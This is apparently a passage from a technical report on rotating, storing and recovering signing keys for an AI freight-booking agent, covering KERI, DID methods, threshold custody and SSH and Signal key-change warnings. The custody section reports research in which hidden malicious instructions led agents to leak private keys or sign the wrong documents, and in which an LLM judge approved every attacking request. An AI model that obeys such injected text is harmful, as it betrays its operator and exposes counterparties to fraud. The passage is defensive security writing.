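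If the firm's own identifier controls the agent's, the terminal must also confirm that the firm's log contains its approval of the agent identifier's inception and of each key rotation.

The terminal doesn't need to trust whoever delivered the log, whether a web server, a business partner or even the thief, because a changed event would fail one of the checks. But the checks can't reveal whether a second log also passes them, so the terminal needs another way to find out.

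### Witnesses, watchers and conflicting histories

The operator chooses the witnesses. Each witness signs a receipt for the first valid version of an event it receives and refuses other versions with the same sequence number, except for recovery after a theft. A witness's identifier is its public key, so the terminal can check a receipt without looking up another log.

The threshold limits what a few dishonest witnesses can do. In the example, each of the first two events needs three receipts from four witnesses. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses, since 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, so two conflicting versions of an event could both pass only if at least two witnesses signed both. After the rotation, the threshold is four receipts from five witnesses, and at least three would have to sign both versions. In both cases the firm can still publish an event when one witness is offline.

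A dishonest operator can choose witnesses who will sign anything, so the terminal also needs its own observers, which KERI calls watchers. A watcher keeps a copy of the first valid version of each event it receives, a rule that ToIP summarizes as "first seen, always seen, never unseen". The log does not list the watchers, so an attacker may not know which ones to deceive.

The firm could send the terminal a log in which the version entry for day 90 names the old model, and send its insurer a log in which that entry names the new one. Both logs could have valid signatures and enough receipts. If the terminal's watchers and the insurer's compare copies, they will find two signed versions of the same event. This proves that something is wrong, but not whether the firm lied or a thief used its keys. Under ToIP's rules, the terminal must then stop relying on the identifier until the firm resolves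 the conflict. If nobody compares copies, the terminal and the insurer will continue to rely on different histories.

### What the thief can sign on day 150

Suppose the booking agent has one signing key, key 1, and the firm keeps key 2 somewhere else. The agent's log contains the inception event from day 1 and an interaction event for the new model on day 90. The thief copies key 1 on day 150, and the firm discovers the theft and rotates the key on day 155.

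Until then, the thief can sign bookings that pass the terminal's checks. The thief can also use key 1 to request new access tokens and try to add interaction events to the log. The thief could use one of these events to approve a new identifier under their control as the agent's helper. If the witnesses accept any event with a valid signature, they will issue receipts for the thief's event. If each witness also requires a separate login, the thief has to break into enough of those accounts to get the required receipts. The firm can also rule out interaction events or helper identifiers at inception.

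The thief can't rotate the keys. On day 155 the firm publishes a rotation that reveals key 2 and commits to key 3. Once the terminal processes the rotation, it rejects new messages signed with key 1. Credentials that name the identifier, such as the cargo insurance, remain usable. Tokens tied to key 1 stop being useful to the firm, and the server that issued them should revoke them.

The firm can also recover from false log entries. Suppose the thief added events 2 and 3. The firm gives its rotation sequence number 2, and KERI's recovery rule lets the rotation replace the thief's event 2 because no rotation has followed that event. Both false events remain in a disputed branch, and the valid log continues from the firm's rotation. The terminal may still have to undo anything it did in response to the false events. ToIP notes that the operator can remain accountable for harm caused with its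 stolen keys.

If the thief makes 12 bookings an hour, a terminal that downloads the log only once a day could accept up to 288 more bookings, as it could with a revocation list.

A rotation event has no field for a date or a reason, so the terminal can't tell from it when the theft happened, or whether there was one. Once the firm says that the theft was on day 150, the terminal can sort the signatures made with key 1:

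| Booking signed with key 1 | What the terminal can conclude |
|---|---|
| The terminal received it before day 150 | It is safe from this theft, and the terminal's own records show when it arrived |
| The terminal received it between day 150 and the rotation | Doubtful. The firm has to compare it with its own list of bookings |
| It has a date of day 120 but arrives on day 160, with no other evidence | Doubtful, because the thief could have backdated it |
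| It arrives on day 160, but the log contains its hash in an event that witnesses confirmed before day 150 | Safe. The booking existed before the theft |
| It is a new request after the rotation | Reject |

To get the fourth result, the firm has to seal its bookings as it goes along. Each evening, it could record one hash of the day's bookings in an interaction event. The terminal would also need a record of when these events arrived, because the events have no date field either.

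If the firm is wrong about the date, the first row is wrong too. If a thief copied the key on day 130 and waited, another 20 days of bookings would appear safe when they might not be.

### If the thief has the next key too

Anyone who has key 2 can take over the identifier. If the thief copies both keys on day 150, the thief can publish a rotation on day 151 that reveals key 2, commits to a key that only the thief has, and replaces the witnesses with servers the thief controls. The old witnesses therefore provide no protection.

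When the firm publishes its own rotation on day 155, the terminal receives a second valid use of key 2. Under the first-seen rule, it keeps the thief's version and rejects the firm's. Another customer that received the firm's version first would do the opposite. The firm cannot undo the theft from inside the log, because one rotation cannot replace another. ToIP accepts that such an attack may capture an identifier permanently and that the only protection is to make the next keys hard to steal.

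That is true of an identifier that stands alone. If the firm has its own KERI identifier and uses it to approve the agent's, the thief's rotation is invalid until an approval also appears in the firm's log. If the firm's software approves the rotation by mistake, the firm and the agent can publish a replacement, provided the false rotation is still the latest. They can no longer recover once the firm has approved a second false rotation. ToIP therefore advises against automatically approving a rotation that changes at least as many witnesses as the old threshold.

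This arrangement suits the booking agent because the firm can guard its company keys more carefully than the agent's. The firm must then be able to approve a rotation quickly, even at night.

Keys can also be dangerous after the firm retires them. Suppose a thief copies key 2 on day 200, when the firm is using it to sign bookings. Key 2 once authorized a rotation, so the thief can forge a version of that rotation with a different next key. The terminal would reject the forgery because it has already accepted the original. A customer that has never seen the log might accept the forgery if the thief could block its access to every honest copy. The firm can reduce this risk by using key 2 only to authorize the rotation and another key for daily signing.

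### Rotation in did:key, did:web, did:webvh and did:plc

Most agents with a DID will not use KERI directly. The rules for changing their keys depend on the DID method:

| Method | What authorizes a new key | If a thief copies the agent's signing key | What history a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| did:key | Nothing. The DID is the key | The firm has to abandon the DID | None |
| did:web | Control of the website | The firm replaces the key on its website. The thief can't, without access to the site | None. The method provides only the current document |
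| did:webvh, default | A key listed in the previous entry | The thief can take over the DID's history if the same key also authorizes updates. Otherwise the firm replaces the key | A hash-linked log |
| did:webvh with pre-rotation | A key whose hash is in the previous entry | The firm replaces the key, using the next update key | A hash-linked log |
| did:plc | One of up to five ranked rotation keys | The firm replaces the key, unless it is also a rotation key. Then the thief can make changes too | A hash-linked log from a central directory |

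OpenVTC's project guide *did:webvh* criticizes did:web for depending on the domain, but that dependence can also help the firm. If a thief takes over the web server, the firm can ask its hosting company or domain registrar to restore access, whereas KERI has no such authority to appeal to.

Pre-rotation takes more work in did:webvh than in KERI. While it is on, every new entry has to list update keys whose hashes are in the previous entry, even if the firm is only changing the address for booking messages. Curran and colleagues forbid an entry from inheriting the old keys, because a thief could use that to get around the commitment. The firm therefore needs the next key for every edit, whereas in KERI it can record routine data with the current one. A thief who forged an entry in a did:webvh log would also have to put it on the firm's website or make the terminal fetch the log from elsewhere.

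Under PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025), a higher-ranked key can be used within 72 hours to override a change made with a lower-ranked one. The social media company Bluesky controls the central directory, which can't forge a change but can refuse a valid one or serve the wrong branch of the identifier's history after a conflict.

ToIP's *did:webs* puts a KERI identifier at the end of a web-based DID. DIF's *Sidetree v1.0.1* uses commitments to public keys for both updates and recovery, so KERI is not the only design that uses such commitments.

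### Changing the signature algorithm

A long-lived agent may outlast its signature algorithm. Replacing the algorithm means rotating to a key of a different type. In KERI, every key starts with a code that identifies its algorithm, so one log can contain keys of several types. The firm can sign with its old type of key today while committing to the hash of a quantum-resistant one.

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. They include SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, which pre-rotation also relies on.

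KERI has a procedure for an operator that is caught unprepared. It assumes that an attacker can compute private keys from public ones but can't reverse a hash. In ToIP's example, an identifier has three signing keys and has committed to three next keys, all of a type that a quantum computer could break. The recovery rotation works as follows:

1. The operator creates three quantum-resistant signing keys, and three more to use at the next rotation.
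2. The rotation event reveals the three old next keys and lists the new signing keys beside them.
3. At least two of the old next keys sign, which satisfies the earlier commitment. At least two of the new signing keys sign as well.
4. The event gives the old keys no weight in later signatures, and commits to the hashes of the three keys in reserve.

Before this event, the attacker could forge bookings and interaction events but not a rotation, because the public keys needed for it were still hidden. The event exposes those keys to attack, but only after they have signed the one rotation they were meant for. ToIP assumes that the witnesses already have the event when the attacker first sees the keys. An attacker who could intercept the event and break the keys within milliseconds might still publish a competing rotation first.

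The procedure should work equally well against a mathematical attack that needs no quantum computer, as long as the hash functions remain secure. The firm should also replace any witnesses that use a weak algorithm, preferably in the same event, because a witness's public key is its identifier and can't change.

Old signatures would be a bigger problem than after an ordinary theft. The attacker could forge any signature under an exposed key and backdate it to when the key was valid. The terminal would need a copy of the log and the bookings that it had saved before the attack in storage protected by stronger cryptography.

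The DID methods are less prepared:

- **did:key:** a new type of key means a new DID.
- **did:web:** the firm can publish a new type of key as soon as the terminal's software supports it. The website's own certificate also has to be safe.
- **did:webvh:** version 1.0 allows one hash algorithm and one signature scheme, so a change needs a new version of the specification. An existing log can then switch to it in a later entry.
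- **did:plc:** an agent can already list a signing key of any type. Rotation keys must use one of two older elliptic-curve algorithms, and PLC Directory expects to add others only slowly.

Whichever method the firm uses, it should first ask the terminal whether its software can check the new signatures. Rotating to an algorithm the terminal doesn't support would stop the bookings, just as a revocation would.

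### Is KERI worth the trouble?

The main argument for KERI, from Smith's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2023), is that when an authority issues a certificate for a new key, nothing cryptographic links the new key to the old one. The counterparty has only the authority's word that both belong to the same holder. Smith compares this to starting over with a new identity. KERI supplies that link, and on day 150 it would stop a thief who had only the signing key.

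However, if the firm loses every key, a certification authority can check its papers and issue a new certificate. With KERI, the firm can't rotate its keys if it loses key 2, and it may lose the identifier if a thief gets its next keys. The terminal already has a contract with the firm and knows whom to call, so it may prefer a system that people can correct.

ToIP also claims that KERI needs no trusted third party and doesn't depend on the security of any other infrastructure. This is true of the signatures and hashes, which the terminal can check itself. But somebody has to see both versions to detect a second history. ToIP expects a global network of watchers to make such conflicts detectable everywhere "eventually", so terminals can't rely on that today. Until then, a terminal that has kept its own copy since day 1 is well protected against a rewritten history, while a new customer depends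 much more on its choice of watchers.

This approach takes considerable work. The specification is 185 pages long and requires a special encoding for every key, hash and signature. A firm that follows the example has to run or rent four witnesses, and later five, for an agent that books trucks. The extra code also creates more places for mistakes, although a shared library would reduce the work for each firm.

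Limited adoption is another weakness of KERI. DIF calls did:web the most widely deployed DID method other than did:key, and neither has pre-rotation. KERI's Internet-Draft was an individual submission that expired in January 2024, so it has no standing at the IETF. GLEIF uses KERI for company credentials, which is a serious deployment but hardly an independent endorsement, because GLEIF also supplies the specification's editor. The terminal may have no software that can read a KERI log.

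KERI is a reasonable choice for a firm that already has a vLEI, because the company identifier can approve the agent's keys and help recover them. For other firms, did:webvh with pre-rotation probably gives the booking agent most of the benefit for less work. It had three complete implementations when version 1.0 came out, and the firm can publish an ordinary did:web document alongside it for customers that can't read the log. Those customers won't get the protection of pre-rotation, so the terminal should read the full log before it extends credit.

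## Storing the keys and recovering from loss, theft or operator failure

Pre-rotation works only while the thief can't get the next key. The freight firm therefore has to decide where to keep each key and who can use it, and it needs a way to recover if a key is lost or the company holding it fails.

### Who should be able to sign

| Who controls the signing key | What this protects against | What it exposes |
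|---|---|---|
| The process that runs the model | Very little, though it is the simplest to set up | A malicious message can make the agent reveal the key or misuse it |
| A separate signing service | The agent copying the key, and requests that break the service's rules | Harmful requests that follow the rules, and break-ins at the service |
| An officer of the firm, who approves each signature | Bad bookings that the officer notices | Delays at night, and approvals given without reading |
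| A hosting company | Poor security at the firm | A dishonest employee of the host, or the host going out of business |
| Several parties jointly | One dishonest or hacked party | Delays, and a lockout if too many parties are unavailable |

As an example of the risk in the first row, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) report in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, lost private keys to a malicious email in under five minutes.

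A separate signing service can check each request against a policy. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, uses this design. According to the paper, the main condition is that the agent's process must not be able to call the signing functions directly, because an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise skip the policy.

The service can also keep the key in a hardware device that signs internally and never releases it. Sambrook and Sovio tested this by hiding malicious instructions in text that agents read. When the key was an ordinary file, the agents leaked it in 8 of 36 runs. With a hardware keystore there was no file to leak, but the agents still signed the wrong document in 16 of 72 runs, because the keystore accepts any request from a valid session. The main tests used a software emulator of the hardware, which makes little difference to the signing result.

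With further checks in place, none of 144 attacks succeeded. In the most important check, the operator registers the hash of the intended document before the agent reads anything, and the service signs only that document.

The freight firm can't register bookings before the agent writes them. Its signing service could instead check the number of containers and the remaining credit, and ask a person about anything unusual. A second language model is a poor substitute for that person. When Sambrook and Sovio used a model as a judge on open-ended tasks, it approved all 264 signing requests, and only a rule requiring human confirmation stopped the attacks.

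### Separating daily signing from key changes

The booking agent runs day and night, so its signing key must always be available. The firm may need its rotation keys only once a year and can keep them offline in another building.

A company that holds both kinds of key can lock the owner out. On the AT Protocol, which Bluesky runs on, the host holds both by default. According to AT Protocol's *account recovery* guide, the server that hosts an account normally holds its only rotation key. kevinak.se (2026) warns that a rogue employee of the host could act in a user's name and shut the user out.

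A stolen key does more damage when accounts share it. *Risks of DID:PLC* (timburks.me, 2026) identifies two rotation keys that Bluesky seems to use for all its new users, so one theft could put every identity created there at risk. The post, by a software developer who claims no special security expertise, adds that routine hosting needs only the signing key.

GLEIF requires the highest protection for the next keys of its own root identifier. The issuers it accredits may protect their next keys less strictly, because GLEIF can help them recover. They must still keep each signer's key in a separate location. GLEIF recommends rotating signing keys every six months to two years, on an unpredictable schedule.

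A key stored in a safe for a year may be unreadable. Its holder can test it without revealing it by computing the public key on an offline machine and comparing the public key's hash with the published commitment.

### One signature from several parties

In KERI, each party to a joint signature has its own key pair, and the terminal checks each signature separately. With threshold signing, the parties hold shares of a single private key. *The FROST Protocol* (Connolly, 2024) describes one such scheme, which is secure as long as an attacker controls fewer parties than the threshold.

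In a two-of-three arrangement, the private key is like the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party knows one point on the line. If the line is y = 7 + 3x, the key is 7 and the shares at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. Because a single share is consistent with any key, it takes two to determine the line. The real scheme uses very large numbers and arithmetic modulo a prime. Each party computes part of the signature from its share, and software combines the parts, so the key is never reconstructed.

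According to the IETF abstract, signing takes two rounds of messages, and software for Ed25519, a common signature type, can check the resulting signature. The terminal therefore needs no new software, but it can't tell which parties signed. If a booking is disputed, the firm would have to search the parties' own records to find out.

### A weighted threshold

Key holders don't all need equal power. In ToIP's example, five keys have weights of 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and signatures are sufficient if their weights add up to at least 1. The freight firm could give the three heavier keys to its security manager, operations director and finance director. It could give the other two to a law firm and an escrow company, which would use its key only under agreed conditions.

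| Who signs | Total weight | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Two officers | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | Yes |
| One officer, the escrow company and the law firm | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1 | Yes |
| One officer and the escrow company | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | No |
| The escrow company and the law firm | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | No |

The two outside companies can't act alone, and the firm doesn't need them while two officers are available. If each key holder were independently unavailable 10% of the time, a rule requiring two of the three officers would fail 2.8% of the time. Adding the outside companies would reduce this to about 0.6%. But failures are often connected. For example, a fire at headquarters could destroy all three officers' keys if the firm kept them there.

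KERI also allows nested weights. The finance director could have keys on three devices and use any two of them to supply the director's weight of 1/2, so the director could still sign after losing one device.

### Keeping some keys in reserve

Reserve rotation lets the outside companies keep their next keys hidden until the firm needs them. With the firm's key holders added, ToIP's example begins like this:

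1. At creation, the firm publishes the hashes of five next keys, with the weights above.
2. At the first rotation, the officers sign with their three keys. The firm commits to three new officer keys and lists the hashes of the two reserve keys again. The outside companies do nothing.
3. At the second rotation, two officers are unavailable. The remaining officer and both outside companies sign, which gives exactly 1. Their keys are now public, so the firm commits to five new ones.

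A key that helps authorize a rotation doesn't need the right to sign afterwards. Later in the example, the reserve keys help authorize another rotation but have a signing weight of 0. The escrow company could therefore help recover the agent's identifier without being able to book containers.

### Letting a custodian sign

Custodial rotation gives daily signing to one party and control over key changes to another. The hosting company could be the custodian and the freight firm the owner. In ToIP's example, each has three keys and needs two signatures:

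1. **Creation.** The firm gives the host the hashes of its three next keys. The host puts them in the inception event and signs it.
2. **Daily work.** The host signs bookings with its own keys.
3. **Replacement.** A new host creates three signing keys and sends the public keys to the firm. The firm writes a rotation event that lists them, reveals its own three keys with a signing weight of 0 and commits to three new ones. Two of the firm's revealed keys and two of the new host's keys sign the event.

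The old host has no role in the replacement and can't block it, but it can keep signing bookings until the terminal receives the rotation. The firm can sign bookings itself only after rotating to its own signing keys.

A dishonest host could also put its own hashes in the inception event when the identifier is created, so the firm should check them before giving the identifier to anyone.

### did:plc: 72 hours to undo a change

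A did:plc identifier has a ranked list of rotation keys, and any of them can change the identifier's record, including the list itself. For example, the firm could rank a key in its safe first, the security manager's key second and the host's key third.

If a thief steals the host's key and replaces all three keys at 18:00 on Friday, the firm has until 18:00 on Monday to submit a correction. The correction must be signed with one of the firm's two higher-ranked keys and point to the last entry before the theft. PLC Directory then treats the thief's change as void but keeps it in the public audit history, where the terminal can still find it. The same 72-hour limit applies if the thief deactivates the identifier.

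The top rotation key also helps if the host shuts down or refuses to cooperate. AT Protocol's guide explains how the owner can use it to name a new host, add a new signing key and remove the old host's key. The owner needs separate backups of the account's data, because the key restores only control of the identifier.

The recovery rule can also help an attacker. A thief with the top key can undo changes that the firm made with lower-ranked keys in the past 72 hours, and no other key can overrule the thief. Even if the thief has only the lowest key, the firm may lose the identifier if nobody checks the log over a long weekend.

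The rule also depends on honest timestamps from the directory. *Design for P2P timestamping guardrails for DID:PLC* (goat.navy) describes an attack by someone who still has an old key, perhaps a host that the firm left months ago. A dishonest directory could accept a change signed with that key and backdate it to before the firm removed the key. The proposed defense is to have the directory sign its timestamps and let anyone record them on a blockchain. timburks.me points out that the attacker would also have to corrupt the independent copies of the log.

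### The Agent Identity Registry: spare devices and registrars

Drake's registry relies on spare security tokens for recovery. The firm enrolls a second token while the first still works, and stores the spare elsewhere. If the first token fails, the firm uses the spare to authorize a replacement, and the registry adds the new token and permanently disables the old one in a single step. Drake offers no recovery without a spare, so that nobody can take over an identity by claiming to have lost a token.

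In this design, any active key can add or disable a device, move the identity to another registrar or permanently retire it. There is no higher-ranked key for such changes. If the booking agent used a software key, the thief on day 150 could replace it the same day, and nobody would have the authority to reverse the change.

An optional "sponsor hold" reduces this danger by having the registry reject these changes until the firm's registrar releases them, perhaps after a phone call or a waiting period. The registrar can block a change but can't make one, and it must publish its maximum release time.

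The hold has two weaknesses. A registrar is not allowed to make the hold harder to release than to turn on, so a firm that wants a phone check before release should choose a registrar that also requires one to turn the hold on. The hold also lapses if the registrar loses its accreditation, and the firm goes without it until it moves to another registrar.

A firm can move its identifier to another registrar without the old registrar's consent, unless the firm has chosen a hold. If the registrar fails, the identifier stays in the registry, but the agent can't get new access tokens through this system until the firm chooses another registrar. If the registry operator fails, a successor restores the records from an escrowed copy. The copy preserves the identifier's history but can't restore a private key that the firm has lost.

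These procedures have had little practical testing, since the reference registry's standard interface doesn't yet support key changes.

### Escrow agents and guardians

An escrow company with a reserve key needs clear instructions about when to use it. The escrow agreement could require a court order, or a request from a named officer that the company confirms by calling a number already on file. In KERI, a rotation takes effect as soon as verifiers accept it, so the agreement must also set any period for objections.

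Some blockchain wallets offer a similar feature called social recovery. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) lists it among the features of programmable wallets, which enforce their owner's rules in code. Typically, the owner appoints guardians, and a majority of them can replace a lost key after a delay during which the owner can cancel the change. A three-day delay would give the freight firm time to stop a false request, but after a real loss it could also leave the firm unable to make bookings for three days.

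Guardians can collude or be tricked by a caller impersonating the owner. The freight firm could reasonably choose a bank, an insurer and a law firm, but not the terminal, which could end up in a dispute with the freight firm over an unpaid bill.

### One arrangement, three failures

Suppose the freight firm uses KERI and combines several of these methods. The hosting company signs bookings with one key, which can't leave its hardware. The officers, the escrow company and the law firm hold the rotation keys, with the weights described above. The outside companies act only after checking a request and waiting 48 hours.

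| What goes wrong | Who can act | How soon | What the terminal sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's hardware fails and destroys the signing key | Two officers, using a new signing key from the host | Within hours. At least two days if only one officer is available | A gap in bookings, then a key change under the same identifier |
| The security manager leaves with a rotation key | The other two officers | The same day | A key change, with no gap in bookings |
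| The firm becomes insolvent | An administrator, with the cooperation of two officers or of one officer and both outside companies | Days or weeks, depending on the appointment | Perhaps nothing at first, then a key change |

Hardware that never releases a key also can't back it up. This is acceptable for the signing key because the officers can replace it. They need to be more careful with the rotation keys, since losing too many would leave the firm unable to change keys.

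**The departing manager.** The manager's key has a weight of only 1/2, but the manager could use it to take over the identifier with help from both outside companies, so the firm must tell both companies about the departure immediately. The other two officers then sign a rotation that removes the manager's key, and the firm cancels the manager's login to the signing service. In did:plc, a manager with the top-ranked key could reverse the removal within 72 hours.

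The firm's insolvency is the most dangerous case for the terminal because the signing key still works. The agent can keep booking on credit for a firm that can't pay until somebody stops it. The key event log doesn't record insolvency, so the terminal has to rely on public notices and a contract that requires the firm to warn it.

The administrator may also find that all three officers have disappeared with their keys. The outside companies have a combined weight of only 1/2, which is too little to change the signing key. Giving each company a weight of 1/2 would solve this, but the companies could then take the identifier from a healthy firm.

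### Copies that share a key

If the firm restores the booking agent from a backup while the original is still running, and both copies have the same key, the terminal can't tell their signatures apart. Zhao and Zhao's rule that only one copy may act doesn't help if the copies ignore it.

Keeping the key in hardware stops it from being copied along with the agent's files, but both copies of the agent may still be able to use the same signing service. The service can record which copy made each request, though the terminal would have to ask the firm for those records. A claim that a key is held in hardware also needs checking. Drake lets registrars accept some keys on the owner's word that they are in a protected part of a processor, and notes that an ordinary software key could pass the same test.

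Numbering the agent's messages would help the terminal detect copies, because two copies that don't coordinate will probably use the same number at some point. A repeated number would show that something was wrong, but not which copy to trust.

Giving each copy its own key, as described earlier, is better. In KERI, whoever controls the agent's main identifier can approve a separate identifier for each copy. ToIP suggests this arrangement for spreading signing work across machines.

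### A checklist for judging a custody plan

1. **Can the model, or any program it starts, read the key or bypass the signing service's checks?** It should be able to do neither.
2. **Which requests will the signing service refuse?** A service that accepts everything from a logged-in agent protects the key but not the counterparty.
3. **Can the party that signs every day also change the keys?** If it can, it may be able to lock the owner out.
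4. **What is the smallest group that could take over the identifier?** In the freight firm's arrangement, it is two officers.
5. **How many lost rotation keys would make recovery impossible?** For the freight firm, losing two officers' keys and one outside company's key would be enough.
6. **Who checks the log during a recovery window?** A 72-hour window is little use to a firm that checks once a week.
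7. **What happens when a key holder leaves?** The operator should change the keys, cancel the person's logins and notify any escrow company the same day.
8. **Who can act if the operator becomes insolvent?** The escrow agreement should name the evidence required and any waiting period.
9. **How quickly will the operator report a theft?** GLEIF gives its accredited issuers 24 hours from learning of a compromise to report any recovery operation.
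10. **Does each running copy have its own key?** If not, the counterparty can't block one copy without blocking them all.
11. **When did the operator last practice a recovery?** The practice should include contacting the reserve key holders, since their phone numbers may be out of date.

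## Responding when a counterparty's key changes

The terminal can't see how the firm manages its keys. If a booking arrives in the agent's name but is signed with an unfamiliar key, the terminal can't tell whether the firm rotated its keys after a theft, the firm lost the old key in a server failure, or a stranger is trying to book on the firm's credit. Server and messaging software has had to handle this problem for years. When a key changes, SSH blocks the connection, Signal usually shows a notice, and WhatsApp shows none by default.

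### Trust on first use in SSH

Secure Shell (SSH) is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Miller (2026), in *Host key update mechanism for SSH*, traces trust on first use to the way SSH clients (the software on the user's side) learn a server's key, called its host key. Trust on first use means accepting a key at first contact and objecting only if it later changes:

1. At the first connection, the server presents its public key. The client shows a short hash of it, the fingerprint, and asks whether to continue. Users often have nothing to compare it with, so they say yes.
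2. The client saves the key beside the server's name in a file called known_hosts.
3. At each later connection, the server signs data from the connection set-up, and the client checks the signature against the saved key.
4. If the server presents a different key, the client shows a warning and, under strict checking, refuses to connect.

An attacker therefore has to intercept the first connection. If that happens, the client saves the attacker's key and shows the warning only when the real server answers.

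According to the warning, someone may be intercepting the connection, or the server may have a new key. The client can't determine which is true. Miller calls an unannounced change "effectively indistinguishable" from an attacker hijacking the connection.

### Announcing a new key under the old one

OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, lets a server introduce new keys before it needs them:

1. The client connects, checks the server's current key and logs the user in.
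2. The server sends a list of all its host keys, including the new one.
3. The client picks out the keys it hasn't saved and asks the server to prove that it holds the private halves.
4. The server signs each new key together with an identifier for this connection, so nobody can reuse the proof on another connection.
5. The client checks the signatures and saves the new keys.
6. After a grace period, the administrator removes the old key. Clients that connected in the meantime switch over without a warning.

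Without the proof in step 4, a malicious server could list another server's public key as its own and later forward the user's connection to that server. The user's commands would then run on the wrong machine.

Miller, an OpenSSH developer, wrote the description as an IETF working-group draft, which has more backing than an individual submission but is not a standard. The April 2026 version was set to expire on October 7. The software is older than the draft, and in October 2020 Miller announced in *UpdateHostkeys now enabled by default* that OpenSSH's client would save announced keys without special configuration.

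Mitterer (2020) objected in the same discussion that an attacker who took over a server could use the feature to hand out their own key, which the administrator might overlook when cleaning up. Mitterer also disliked sending a stronger key over a connection protected by a weaker one. Miller (2020) replied to the second point that the result is "strictly no worse than continuing to use the old key". That is true while the old key is in use, but not if an administrator later removes the stolen key and leaves the attacker's in place.

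Pre-rotation prevents this as long as the next key is safe, and the firm can keep that key offline. An SSH server, by contrast, needs its new private key online to prove that it holds the key.

### GitHub's replacement key in 2023

Advance notice doesn't help when a key must be replaced immediately. In March 2023, GitHub discovered that the private half of one of its SSH host keys had briefly appeared in a public repository. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), the company had no reason to believe that anyone had abused the key, but replaced it at about 05:00 UTC on March 24 as a precaution. An announcement signed with the exposed key would have been weak evidence that the new key was GitHub's, because anyone who had copied the old key could have signed one too.

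Clients that had saved the old key then showed the warning. On a Perl developers' mailing list, Dave Mitchell asked whether GitHub had changed its key or this was an attack. Mottram (2023), in *Re: github changed ssh key?*, answered with a link to GitHub's announcement. That was good evidence because GitHub's website uses a different key and certificate from its SSH service.

GitHub also published the new fingerprint and two commands, one to delete the old key from the user's file and one to download the current keys over the web and save them. A user who ran only the first would have gone back to trusting whatever key arrived next. An attacker intercepting connections on March 24 would also have been harder to notice, because users could attribute the warning to GitHub's key change.

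GitHub announced that it had replaced its RSA host key, but automated jobs had nobody to read the announcement. In *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, a 2023 mailing-list thread, one participant reports more than 100 emails about failed build jobs. Clients that used GitHub's other two types of host key, which had not changed, were unaffected. An agent's operator can get the same benefit by registering a second key with each counterparty in advance and storing it separately from the first.

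### Signal's safety numbers and WhatsApp's silence

In messaging apps, the provider's server hands out users' public keys. A dishonest provider, or someone who hacked its server, could give Alice a false key for Bob and Bob a false key for Alice, then read their messages. Signal lets users check for this with a safety number, which combines numbers derived from both people's keys. If Alice and Bob see the same safety number, they have each other's real keys.

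A contact's Signal safety number can change when someone reinstalls the app or gets a new phone. Signal's *What is a safety number?* explains that the app then shows a notice in the chat. If the user had marked the contact as verified, the user must also approve the change before sending another message. Engadget's *Signal tests changes to how users verify secure contacts* (2017) described this difference between verified and unverified contacts while Signal was testing it.

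WhatsApp has a similar 60-digit code. But according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Upgrading WhatsApp security*, the app doesn't tell users that a contact's key has changed unless they turn on security notifications. Comparing codes by hand also scales badly, since each pair of people has a different code. Meta (2023), which owns WhatsApp, calculates that a group of 100 people would need 4,950 comparisons, and more whenever somebody changed phones.

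### Did people understand the warnings?

The apps have changed since the best-known user studies were done. In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues subjected 28 computer science students in Vienna to a simulated attack. All noticed that something was wrong, because their messages didn't go through. But 21 failed to compare the keys correctly, and 13 of those believed they had succeeded. Six thought tapping "Accept" on the new key had verified their contact. Even a correct comparison could leave participants confused. One reacted with "Well great, and now what?", and three of the seven who compared the keys correctly thought the app was malfunctioning.

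*Is that you, Alice?*, a 2017 study by Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, tested 36 pairs of people on WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. When participants knew only about the general threats, 14% found and completed the key comparison, which researchers call the authentication ceremony. Explaining why the comparison mattered raised this to 79%. The task still took too long for everyday use, and the results don't show whether participants understood what the comparison protected them from.

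Yadav, Gosain and colleagues report in *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* (2022) that a follow-up redesign of Signal got 90% of participants through the ceremony. In *Something isn't secure, but I'm not sure how that translates*, Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019) questioned whether getting people through the ceremony was the right goal. They tested Signal's existing notices on 45 pairs of participants, then rewrote the notices to explain the risk. Understanding improved and more people checked, but some who understood the risk reasonably decided that checking wasn't worth the effort for their conversation.

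Häring, Grohs and colleagues (*Can Johnny be a whistleblower?*, 2024) gave 18 people a strong reason to care by asking them to play whistleblowers contacting journalists under an authoritarian government. Participants could compare safety numbers, scan a code, or ask the journalist to prove control of a known online account. One participant acted unsafely because of the new account-based method, and six more failed to detect the attack for other reasons.

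These were small laboratory studies, mostly of young people and students, so their percentages won't apply to a port terminal. Software also removes the most common mistake, because it can compare two keys without error. But an employee who receives an alert at 3 a.m. still has to decide what it means, so the alert should name the person to call and show the fingerprint to compare. The employee shouldn't be able to clear it by pressing "Accept".

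### How many warnings are attacks?

People who ignore these warnings are usually right, because harmless key changes are much more common than attacks. Suppose that when agents connect to the terminal, 1 connection in 100 brings a harmless key change and 1 in 100,000 brings an attack. Then 100,000 connections bring 1,000 harmless changes and 1 attack. If each causes a warning, 1 warning in 1,001, or about 0.1%, is for an attack.

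Now suppose the old key signs 99% of the harmless changes and the terminal's software accepts those without a warning. Only 10 harmless changes still cause a warning. The attack also causes one, provided the attacker can't sign with the old key, so 1 warning in 11, or about 9%, is an attack.

In general, if h is the rate of harmless changes, a is the rate of attacks and s is the share of harmless changes that the old key signs, the share of warnings that are attacks is a / (a + h(1 − s)). The table uses the same rates as above:

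| Harmless changes signed by the old key | Warnings per 100,000 contacts | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 101 | 1% |
| 99% | 11 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 2 | 50% |

If each warning takes 10 minutes to investigate, finding one attack takes 167 hours in the first row and less than 2 hours in the third. A terminal can reasonably ask its staff to take the 11 warnings seriously. But the benefit depends on nearly all operators signing their changes. If the share who sign falls from 99% to 90%, the warnings become about nine times less informative.

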